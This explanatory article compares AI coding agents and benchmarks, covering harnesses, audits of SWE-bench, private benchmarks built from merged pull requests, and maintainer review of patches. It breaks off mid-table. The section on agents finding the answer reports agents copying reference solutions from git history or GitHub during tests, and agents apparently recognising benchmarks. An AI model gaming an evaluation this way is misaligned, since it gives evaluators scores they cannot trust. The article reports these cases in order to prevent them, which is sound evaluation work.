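# Comparing AI coding agents on real repositories: harnesses, bug finding, planning and over-engineering

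## Coding agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A coding agent is a program that reads, changes and runs code in response to a request in plain language. It combines a language model, which is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, with ordinary software called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. The model cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The harness does this for it, and also supplies the instructions and tools, records the conversation and applies the rules for stopping. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are models. Each agent is a particular model in a particular harness, and many models can run in more than one harness.

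Most public evidence about which agents work well comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked automatically. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI had stopped backing two of the best-known coding benchmarks, one it had built and one it had recommended. Knowing what an agent does with a task and how a benchmark marks the result helps explain why.

### From bug report to patch

Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in its username check. The check allowed letters, digits and a few symbols, but it also accepted a name that ended in a line break. This happened because the check's pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break. Ending the pattern in `\Z` instead fixes the bug.

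Suppose a developer passes the bug report to an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's harness. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the working folder, and the developer's request into a prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a short stretch of text, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Once translated back into text, the reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, a request for the harness to run something.

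For the username bug, the model's first reply would probably be a tool call to search the repository (the project's folder of code and its history) for the name of the faulty check. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. In its next replies, the model might call tools to open `validators.py`, then replace `$` with `\Z`, then run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error text to the prompt, and the model can try something else. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, for instance to report that the bug is fixed.

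The prompt stays short for a two-line fix, but Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and each query includes the whole history so far. The prompt and the reply together must also fit inside the model's context window, a fixed limit on the tokens in any one query. When the conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction.

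At the end of a coding task, the developer keeps a patch, the set of changes to the project's files. The agent's closing message does not prove that the patch works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The usual way to check a patch is to run tests that the agent has never seen.

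### How SWE-bench marks a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned old bug fixes into benchmark tasks with very little manual work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests, because these changes probably included a test for the fix. Then they ran the tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

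The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the human fix, which researchers call the gold patch, or the tests that will decide the result. These hidden tests come in two groups:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new. For the username bug, such a test would submit a name with a line break at the end and check that Django rejects it.
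- Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass. They catch a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another, for example by rejecting ordinary names as well.

A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit, and the patch's length and readability don't affect the result. The main score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks that the agent resolves. Because a model's output varies between attempts, careful evaluators run the agent several times on each task. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial.

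The typical task is a small change in a large codebase. Jimenez and colleagues report that, on average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes 33 lines. The best model in their first tests, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out some files and the model wrote its patch from those, rather than working in a loop like the one above.

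### Two audits by OpenAI

OpenAI published a cleaned-up subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. Model launches regularly included SWE-bench Verified scores, and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes the scores then spreading to sales decks and companies' adoption plans. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting them. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

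OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour missing from the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

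The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model kept failing and which were therefore most likely to be faulty. The roughly 82 faulty tasks among those 138 make up 16% of the full 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated a much lower 5 to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, after checking 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed. An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, so a top score of 80.9% left little room for honest improvement.

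The second problem was contamination. The models' training data had included the tasks and sometimes the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task, and used another model to judge how much they could recall. All three could reproduce gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Given only the ID of the username bug task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern, including `\Z`. The test shows that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI published individual cases and no overall rate, so it is unclear how many points this added to any model's score.

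The two problems also make each other worse. If a test depends on a name that the issue never gives, a model can pass it by remembering the original fix but not by reasoning alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling roughly which Django release introduced it.

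In February, OpenAI advised moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from the data company Scale AI. When it launched, most leading models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best models resolved about 23% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Eight months later, the top score was 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its advice in July 2026.

The audit behind that reversal, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automatic filter that checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the repository and ran tests before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all 731. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of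 about 30% lies between the two. Nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so neither count includes faults it missed.

Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts turned up again, all of which make agents look worse than they are. Other tests make agents look better, because they covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. These faults make the top score of 80.3% hard to interpret. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound one would reach 72.6%, so at least 7 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it is at least 14. Weak tests probably explain part of this, but OpenAI's two reviews found them to be the main fault in only 4.1% and 9.4% of all tasks. The rest would have to come from lucky guesses or memorised solutions.

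Artificial Analysis, a ranking company, gave up on SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. It removed the benchmark from its index in June 2026, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. The problems extend beyond SWE-bench and its descendants. In May, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks for agents, had to repair 28 of its 89 tasks, and one agent's score rose by 12.1% as a result.

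Ganhotra objects that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can drop the broken ones and recompute the scores. He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark where one exists. The labs acknowledge part of the problem, and he points to the footnotes about memorisation beside the scores in the launch posts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

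Even a benchmark with flawless tasks may not show how well an agent would work on a team's own code. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, 87% of all the tasks are bug fixes, and around 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A company that mostly builds new features in a private codebase learns little from results on these tasks. This is one reason for benchmarks made from private code, such as the one described in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026).

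### Model, harness and task set

A comparison of coding agents can vary the model, the harness or the task set. If two of these change at once, readers cannot attribute a difference in scores to either one alone.

Benchmarks' task sets change more often than their names do. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. It notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI expects its own omissions to matter very little. The changes to Artificial Analysis's coding index have been larger. The index went through eight versions between May and November 2026, and a score from the first has almost nothing in common with a score from the latest.

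In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits. When it reran the same key models, their scores rose significantly.

Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries from May and June 2026 show that the choice of harness can change a ranking. The leaderboard lists six models both in their makers' harnesses and in Terminus 2, a plain harness from the benchmark's own team. GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable take the top two places in both settings, but in a different order.

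| Model | In its maker's harness | In Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 (Codex CLI) | 78.2% ± 2.4 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 83.1% ± 2.0 (Claude Code) | 80.4% ± 2.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points in the first column and trails by 2.2 in the second. Both gaps are within the stated margins, so the table does not show which model is better. GPT-5.5 ranks first on this leaderboard in Codex CLI and fifth in another harness. A leaderboard that mixes harnesses ranks pairs of model and harness. Artificial Analysis describes each row of its index as "an agent variant, not a model".

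One remedy is to run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, did this with Terminus 2 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reasoning that a uniform setup is fairer than each developer's own. But Brand and Denain argue that developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others, and they found in their own tests that some models often failed tasks because they called the tools incorrectly. Scores from a shared harness therefore depend partly on how well each model suits that harness.

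The right design depends on the decision. A team that likes its harness and wants to know whether a new model is worth the price should keep the harness fixed and change only the model. A team choosing between Codex CLI and Claude Code will get the model and the harness together, so it should compare the pairs as it would use them, on the same tasks.

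## Building a benchmark from a team's own merged changes

A merged pull request already contains most of a benchmark task. It describes a change, includes code that the team accepted and often comes with tests. Git keeps every earlier version of the repository, so a team can restore the code as it stood before the change and ask an agent to make the change again. SWE-bench did this with public Python projects. Several companies have done it with private code, which matches their own work and is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

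Two detailed accounts appeared in the summer of 2026. In July, *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, described how Databricks, a data and AI company, tested agents on changes its engineers had made across a codebase in more than ten languages. In August, the health company Fullscript published results from 36 tasks, all from a service that interprets patients' lab results for practitioners. Both companies followed roughly the same steps.

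### Choosing the changes

Databricks merges thousands of changes a day, so Gaba and colleagues could be strict about which ones they used. They took only recent changes, which reflect the company's current frameworks and conventions, and dropped commits by bots and changes written entirely by AI. Each remaining change needed high-quality tests and had to stay within a few modules. The final selection had to cover the company's typical work, from Scala services to the web front end.

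These filters favor changes with good tests and tidy boundaries, which are easier to grade than the average change and probably easier to make. The rule against AI-written code will get harder to follow as agents write more of the team's code, because the team may have to go further back in its history to find enough human-written changes.

Fullscript sorted six months of merged commits by the part of the system they touched, then set the sizes of eight task families to match. It gave extra weight to changes in data formats that other software relies on, because mistakes there have serious consequences. In 13 of the 36 tasks, the agent doesn't change any code but reviews it, answers questions about the repository or plans a design.

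InstaLILY, a company that builds its own coding agent, Lily, says in *Every merged PR is a benchmark* that most merged changes are unsuitable for a benchmark. The company rejects very large merges with no single purpose, interface changes too broad to define precisely, and minor housekeeping, and it records the reason for each rejection.

### Writing the request

The original description of a pull request often reveals the fix. For the Django username bug, it might explain why `$` should be `\Z`, so an agent that reads it only has to find the line and make the change. It would be better to tell the agent that the site accepts usernames ending in a line break and ask for a fix.

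Gaba and colleagues usually rewrote descriptions to state the problem or goal and any constraints, without the solution or any explanation of why a fix was right. InstaLILY goes further and uses the language of a coworker or customer, with no file paths. Fullscript gives the agent a short brief along with the standing instructions a developer would find in the repository.

Benchmark builders can also remove too much from a task description. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that looks for names and file paths that hidden tests depend on but the description never gives. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that relied on a name or path the agent could not have inferred. The parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. When Ding withheld a single hidden name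 from each reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

In four other benchmarks, how often this happened seemed to depend on how the tasks were made. A third or more of the tasks were affected when the descriptions came from release notes or AI summaries, but almost none were when someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. This is a risk for any team that plans to have a model summarise its old pull requests. Databricks used AI to generate candidate tasks, but its engineers then checked each one by hand and improved unclear descriptions.

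A test can fairly require a name that the task doesn't state if a careful developer would find it by searching the codebase, which is impossible when the name first appears in the fix. InstaLILY read the transcripts of 22 tasks that the agent had failed on every attempt and found that in 11 of them the logic was right but a detail was wrong. Sometimes the agent had invented a field name when the codebase already had one.

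### Holding back the tests and checking them

The team next removes the tests that came with the original change. Databricks's build system records which tests depend on which files, so Gaba and colleagues could run every test that depended on a file in the original pull request. Many of these are pass-to-pass tests.

Some tests needed rewriting first. One required the program's output to match an exact string, so correct solutions sometimes failed because their output varied. The engineers changed it to check the program's behaviour instead. They made these repairs by hand, without AI.

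Fullscript, like SWE-bench, runs each code task's hidden tests once on the old code and once with the reference fix applied, and checks that they go from failing to passing. If they pass on the old code, an agent could succeed by doing nothing. If they fail after the reference fix, either the test environment is broken or the tests check something else. Fullscript runs the check through its whole grading system, where the reference fix must score 100 and an empty patch must not count as resolved.

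A test can pass this check and still be poor. For example, a test that calls a function introduced by the change will fail on the old code with an import error, whatever the function is meant to do. An agent might pass part of that test just by creating an empty function with the right name. InstaLILY rejects these tests and requires the old code to fail by behaving incorrectly.

The two-run check also cannot reveal a test that accepts only the original solution, because it tries no other. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks written by working engineers, adds more trial patches. A patch with no effect must score zero. Nearly half of the tasks also include an alternative solution, a lazy solution and a patch that tries to trick the grader, and the grader must classify each correctly. Even one alternative solution and one lazy solution per task would catch many of the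 faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Running the agents and grading their work

Each trial needs a fresh copy of the code, so nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. Fullscript uses git worktrees, which are separate working folders attached to the same repository. InstaLILY builds a closed environment for each task. Gaba and colleagues ran each harness with its standard settings and the tools Databricks engineers normally have, so the results apply to the setup people would use in practice.

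When an agent declared a task finished, Databricks saved the agent's code, put the hidden tests back and ran them to grade the task as a pass or a fail. The company chose not to have a language model judge correctness because it had found that such judges reward answers that sound right.

Fullscript counts a code task as resolved if the hidden tests pass and no other check fails. It also gives a separate score from 0 to 100 that estimates how much of the work an engineer could keep. A patch that edits the right file and passes half the tests therefore scores higher than one that changes nothing relevant, but any breach of a clinical safety rule or an agreed data format sets the score to zero. Part of this score measures similarity to the reference fix, which could penalise a good solution that takes a different approach.

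Code reviews and plans have no tests to run, so Fullscript compares them with a hidden checklist and requires the agent to catch every item marked critical. It uses an Anthropic model to judge free text. Neither company's pass rate measures whether a maintainer would want to merge a patch that passes its tests.

Failures in the test system need their own category. In one InstaLILY experiment, all 20 tasks from one codebase stopped with errors because the grader could not download a private software package. InstaLILY left those trials out of its averages. Counting them as failures would have lowered the agent's score for a fault in the grader.

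### When agents find the answer

Private code offers good protection against memorised solutions. It does not stop an agent from finding the solution during the test.

In Databricks's early experiments, a few scores looked too good. The engineers read the records of the agents' actions and found that the real solution was still in the repository. Restoring old files does not erase later commits, and an agent with a command line can look through them. Gaba and colleagues prevented this by disconnecting the working copy from the repository during each run.

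Superconductor, a company that sells custom benchmarks, found the same problem in its own. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) reports an audit of 339 attempts at ten merged pull requests by 38 combinations of agent and settings. In 49 attempts, the agent retrieved the real solution. It reused that solution directly in 32 of them and relied on it while writing its own in the other 17. Agents mostly found the solution through git, but in 12 attempts they used GitHub's search, command-line tool or API, which cleaning up the local files alone would not have prevented.

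Rajendhran calls this cheating, although some of it would be sensible in ordinary work. In one work log, the agent notices that the feature already exists on the main branch and copies the commit across. A developer might welcome the saved effort, but the attempt is useless for measuring whether the agent can build the feature.

The leak also helped some models far more than others. Twenty of 30 attempts by Grok 4.5 showed signs of it, but only one by Fable 5 in Claude Code did. Superconductor's fix removes every link to later commits but keeps the history from before the task, so agents can still use git to learn how the code developed. It also blocks access to GitHub. After the company reran the affected attempts, Grok 4.5 on its extra-high setting in Cursor fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. The work logs from the new runs contained no sign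 of the merged solutions, though two agents tried to fetch more history.

Public tasks are even more exposed, because the answer is on the open internet. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared harnesses mainly on SWE-bench Verified. In their early runs with web access, agents fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model. They then had to install one harness's search program in advance, because that harness, OpenCode, normally downloads it when first needed. A team that cuts off the network should check that every agent still has its tools.

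Benchmark builders can accidentally leave the answer in the environment where the agent works. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the SWE-Bench Pro containers included the repository's full git history, which contained the commit with the reference solution.

Newer models may look harder for such shortcuts. Snorkel (2026), a data company, checked trials on its Senior SWE-Bench for signs that the agent had recognised the task as a benchmark. It found such signs in 49.0% of trials with Fable 5, compared with 16.7% with Opus 4.8 and 2.0% with GPT-5.5. They tended to appear when an agent was looking for an existing solution. The sample covered only 50 tasks, but the result gives teams a reason to keep reading work logs after they have blocked the known shortcuts.

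### What Databricks found

Opus 4.8 completed 87% of Databricks's tasks at an average cost of $1.94 each. Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, completed 81% and cost more, at $2.09 a task. Its tokens were about 1.7 times cheaper, but it used 1.9 times as many. Gaba and colleagues explain that Sonnet worked for longer and read more.

GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), statistically tied with Opus on quality and cost about a third less, at $1.28 a task. The models and harnesses fell into three rough tiers, with GLM 5.2 in the top one. No single company offered the best quality at every price, and the best choices included OpenAI, Anthropic and open models.

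Databricks also looked at what its engineers ask agents to do. About a quarter of the work was low complexity and around 60% was medium, yet the default models had always been the most expensive. The company decided to send more of the simpler work to cheaper models such as Haiku and GPT 5.4 Mini.

To test the harness alone, Gaba and colleagues ran the same model, at the same reasoning setting, in both its maker's own harness (Claude Code or Codex) and Pi, a minimal harness with few tools and short instructions. Pi sent the model about a third as much text per turn. The cost per task differed significantly between the harnesses, in some cases by more than a factor of two.

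The result supports a claim about cost only. The post's opening summary says the harness "dramatically impacts cost and quality", but the section describing the actual comparison reports that quality stayed the same.

The post does not give the number of tasks, so it is unclear whether the six-point gap between Opus and Sonnet comes from a handful of tasks or several dozen. Databricks also has a commercial interest in some of the conclusions, including the finding that companies need a mixture of models. It promotes Omnigent as a way to switch between models and harnesses, and it used its own product, Unity AI Gateway, to record engineers' use of agents. The cost comparison is still useful, especially because Sonnet's lower token price would have led many buyers to the wrong answer.

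### What Fullscript found

Fullscript first compared three Claude models in Claude Code, with one trial per task. The agents could use the company's usual skills, which are add-on packs of instructions and tools. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 22 of the 36 tasks and Opus 4.8 resolved 21.

Fullscript then wanted to include two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Qwen3 Coder Next. They could not load the skills in its setup, so the company turned the skills off and reran the Claude models. This time Opus came out ahead.

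| Model | Resolved, skills on | Resolved, skills off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| GLM-5 | not tested | 20 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | not tested | 15 of 36 |

The skills may have been holding Opus back, or its results may have changed by chance, since Fullscript notes that the same task can pass in one round and fail in the next. One trial per task is too few to tell which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether Sonnet or Opus is better. Haiku clearly trailed both in each round.

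The average scores from the first round were even closer, at 89.4 for Sonnet, 88.6 for Opus and 84.9 for Haiku. This is partly because failed attempts still score highly. Even if every resolved task had earned the full 100, the unresolved ones would have averaged about 73 for each model, so failing several more tasks would lower a model's average by only a few points.

GLM-5 did well on the two largest groups of code tasks, passing all six on recommendation logic and six of eight on safety rules, but it was slow, taking 10 to 17 minutes a task. The models differed more on code review, where Sonnet passed all five tasks and Qwen passed none. Fullscript warns that its harness was tuned for Claude and that an Anthropic model judged the free text, so the test may account for some of the open models' lower scores.

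The next comparison covered the skills themselves, using only the 23 code tasks. Superpowers is an open-source pack of skills, and thermo-nuclear is a strict code-quality review.

| Model | No added pack | Superpowers | Thermo-nuclear | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

Eight of the nine combinations with an added pack did at least as well as the same model without one, but the largest gain was two tasks. Using both packs never beat the better single pack. The improvement was mostly in safety rules, where Opus went from four resolved tasks to six and Sonnet from five to seven. Sonnet's total rose by only one, so it must have lost a task elsewhere. Fullscript concludes that teams should turn on a skill for the kinds of work where they have measured a benefit. This is sensible, though a difference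 of one or two tasks is weak evidence for any particular skill.

Finally, Fullscript ran Sonnet on all 36 tasks in both Claude Code and Pi. It recalculated the costs from one price list, because harnesses count tokens and report prices differently.

| Measure | Claude Code | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 18 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Average score | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Input tokens | 61.9 million | 35.3 million |
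| Output tokens | 546,000 | 457,000 |
| Total cost | $35.28 | $22.66 |
| Average time per task | 4 min 1 s | 6 min 38 s |

The two harnesses had the same outcome on 30 tasks. Of the other six, Pi alone resolved five and Claude Code alone resolved one. Pi's wins were mainly in planning and review. Pi cost about a third less overall and about half as much per resolved task ($1.03 against $1.96). Claude Code was faster because its larger set of tools let it finish in fewer, bigger steps.

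The results don't quite support Fullscript's conclusion, drawn from the 30 matching verdicts, that the model matters much more than the harness. The four-task gap between harnesses was larger than either gap between Sonnet and Opus, and Fullscript does not report how often two models' verdicts matched on the same tasks. Sonnet in Claude Code also resolved 22, 24 and 18 tasks in the three comparisons, under somewhat different settings, so the gap between harnesses, 18 against 22, may be due to chance.

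Fullscript decided, mainly because of cost, to use Sonnet by default and keep Opus for difficult changes to data formats. In the first comparison, where a run was one model's attempt at one task, Fullscript lists costs of $3.91 per run for Sonnet and $8.92 for Opus. At that price, 36 tasks would cost about $141 with Sonnet, four times the $35.28 in the harness comparison. Fullscript does not explain the difference, but the ratio between the two models' costs may still be sound.

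Databricks, by contrast, found that Opus was slightly cheaper than Sonnet. The two companies tested different versions of Sonnet on different work, so both could be right. A team that relied on either result without testing could easily choose the more expensive model for its own tasks.

### How Cursor and Ramp do it

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, so it can collect the request that led to each piece of code, which most companies cannot do. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the developer's original request to the agent. The company uses these pairs of requests and solutions in its internal benchmark, CursorBench, and many of them come from its own codebase.

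This avoids rewriting descriptions, but the requests can be very short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". A request like that may have many good solutions, and tests from the original change might reject all but one. Cursor therefore uses AI agents as graders, the kind of approach Databricks rejected, but an AI grader can pass work that only looks good.

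Cursor can also compare the grader's verdicts with controlled experiments on live users, in which it tracks several signs of whether the agent's work helped them. In one experiment, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match these live results better than public benchmarks do. A company without thousands of users could not run the same check.

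According to Epoch AI, CursorBench covers planning, code review, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and questions about the codebase, as well as bug fixes. The public leaderboard lists each model's cost, tokens and number of steps, usually at several levels of reasoning effort.

Cursor sells its own models, although Anthropic's article calls it an unusually neutral judge because it supports every major model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent benchmarks, but first on CursorBench when all the models ran at default settings. CursorBench may favour a model that Cursor trained for its own product and users, in which case the result would be more relevant to Cursor's customers than to everyone else.

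Ramp, a financial technology company, built a private benchmark, Ramp SWE-Bench, from its own codebase in June 2026. It tests background agents, which work without a developer watching, on financial software. InstaLILY says Ramp used the benchmark only for measurement. InstaLILY uses its own tasks both to measure a harness and to improve it, which adds the risk that the harness can get better only at those tasks. To check for this, it kept one codebase out of the tuning.

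### Why routine tasks stop separating good models

Benchmark builders call a task saturated when every model passes it. Such a task adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot help identify the best model, though it can show that a cheap model is good enough.

This happened quickly to SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, the top three models had scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, according to Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks and has since archived this one. The gap between first and third is four tasks out of 500. OpenAI had found faulty tasks in this set, so memorised fixes may also explain part of the scores.

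A private benchmark can saturate in the same way, especially if it faithfully samples a team's work, because most of that work is routine. In Fullscript's first round, all three Claude models passed every task on recommendation logic. They differed mainly on safety rules, where Sonnet passed six of eight tasks and Haiku three, and on data formats, where Opus passed two of four and Haiku none. Many of these tasks had a hidden difficulty, such as a rule that applied across several parts of the system and that the obvious patch would break, and a few such tasks decided most of the ranking.

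One response is to replace the easy tasks. Terminal-Bench now removes any task that all the latest models solve five times out of five. Cursor added longer problems to CursorBench. Three leading results on an earlier version were 63.2%, 64.3% and 64.8%, while Cursor's own Composer 2.5 scores 27.7% on version 4.0.

Pigott selected tasks because they were difficult for current models. The median request was 148 words long, but the median reference solution changed 471 lines. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and the weakest models scored between 32% and 34%, a much wider spread than in Fullscript's average scores. Partial credit also helps, because a task that no model completes would otherwise be no more useful for comparing models than one that every model completes.

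A benchmark made only of hard tasks doesn't represent the team's work. Databricks's most practical finding, that cheaper models could handle much of what its engineers asked for, depended on including ordinary tasks. A team that wants to cut costs needs those tasks in its benchmark. If it wants to know which model to trust with a difficult change, it should report results on the hard tasks separately, since the easy ones will otherwise hide most of the difference between models.

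## Judging whether a patch that passes its tests is worth merging

An agent could fix the Django username bug by leaving `$` in the faulty pattern and adding a second check that rejects any name ending in a line break, along with a helper function and a setting to turn the check off. The hidden tests would pass, but a maintainer would probably send the patch back, because changing `$` to `\Z` fixes the bug without adding code to maintain.

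Hidden tests check the program's behaviour only on the inputs their author chose. A patch can therefore pass while leaving the same faulty pattern in a second check that no test covers. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether the agent made changes nobody asked for. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a narrow notion of correctness that often leaves users to do the rest of the checking. They found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the human ones, which gives the reviewer more to read. Tests that the agent writes itself help less than they seem to, because a developer also has to check whether those tests capture the right behaviour.

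### METR asks the maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, published a study of whether agent patches that pass their tests are worth merging. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, and paid them by the hour. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly all of the patches had passed the hidden tests.

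The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The newest dates from September 2025, so all five are now old. The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection.

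METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest achievable rate and divided every acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that had passed the tests. The unadjusted acceptance rate was between a third and a half of the models' resolve rate.

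To check whether the maintainers were just being too strict, METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, but the agents' scores were again only about half their test scores.

Some patches were rejected for style, verbose code or ignoring project standards. Others had more serious problems, such as breaking other code or not properly fixing the reported problem, even though they had passed every hidden test. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches rejected for not working. With Opus 4, more of the failures were about code quality alone, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

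With 47 patches, chance could move the 68% ceiling by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins leave this out. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that reviewer's standards may explain part of the gap there.

METR acknowledges that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers could not consult automated project checks, which made the review less realistic, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories and one harness. I would not apply its figure of one half to the models of late 2026, but the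 study is good evidence that a resolve rate can overstate how much finished work an agent delivers.

### Basic and tasteful solves

Human review is too slow to repeat for every new model, so newer benchmarks try to automate part of it. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, mostly based on pull requests by engineers with at least 100 commits in the repository. The instructions read like messages to a colleague. One sample bug report is 549 characters long, compared with 5,888 for the SWE-Bench Pro task that Snorkel AI shows beside it.

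Short instructions leave the agent free to choose its own function names and structure, which makes fixed tests harder to write. Snorkel AI therefore uses tests written in advance to check behaviour. For new features, a second agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then follows an expert's recipe to write further tests that fit each patch, which typically adds about 6% to the token cost of a trial. Like Fullscript, Snorkel AI first checks its grading on the reference solution and an empty patch, three times each.

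A patch that passes both sets of tests counts as a basic solve. To count as a "tasteful" solve, it must also pass four quality gates: a rubric for the task, a check for bloat, a check that it follows the codebase's practices, and a comparison with the expert's solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the last two, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. An average above 2 out of 5 passes, which is a fairly low threshold.

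These were some of the scores in late November 2026, all in the same harness. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
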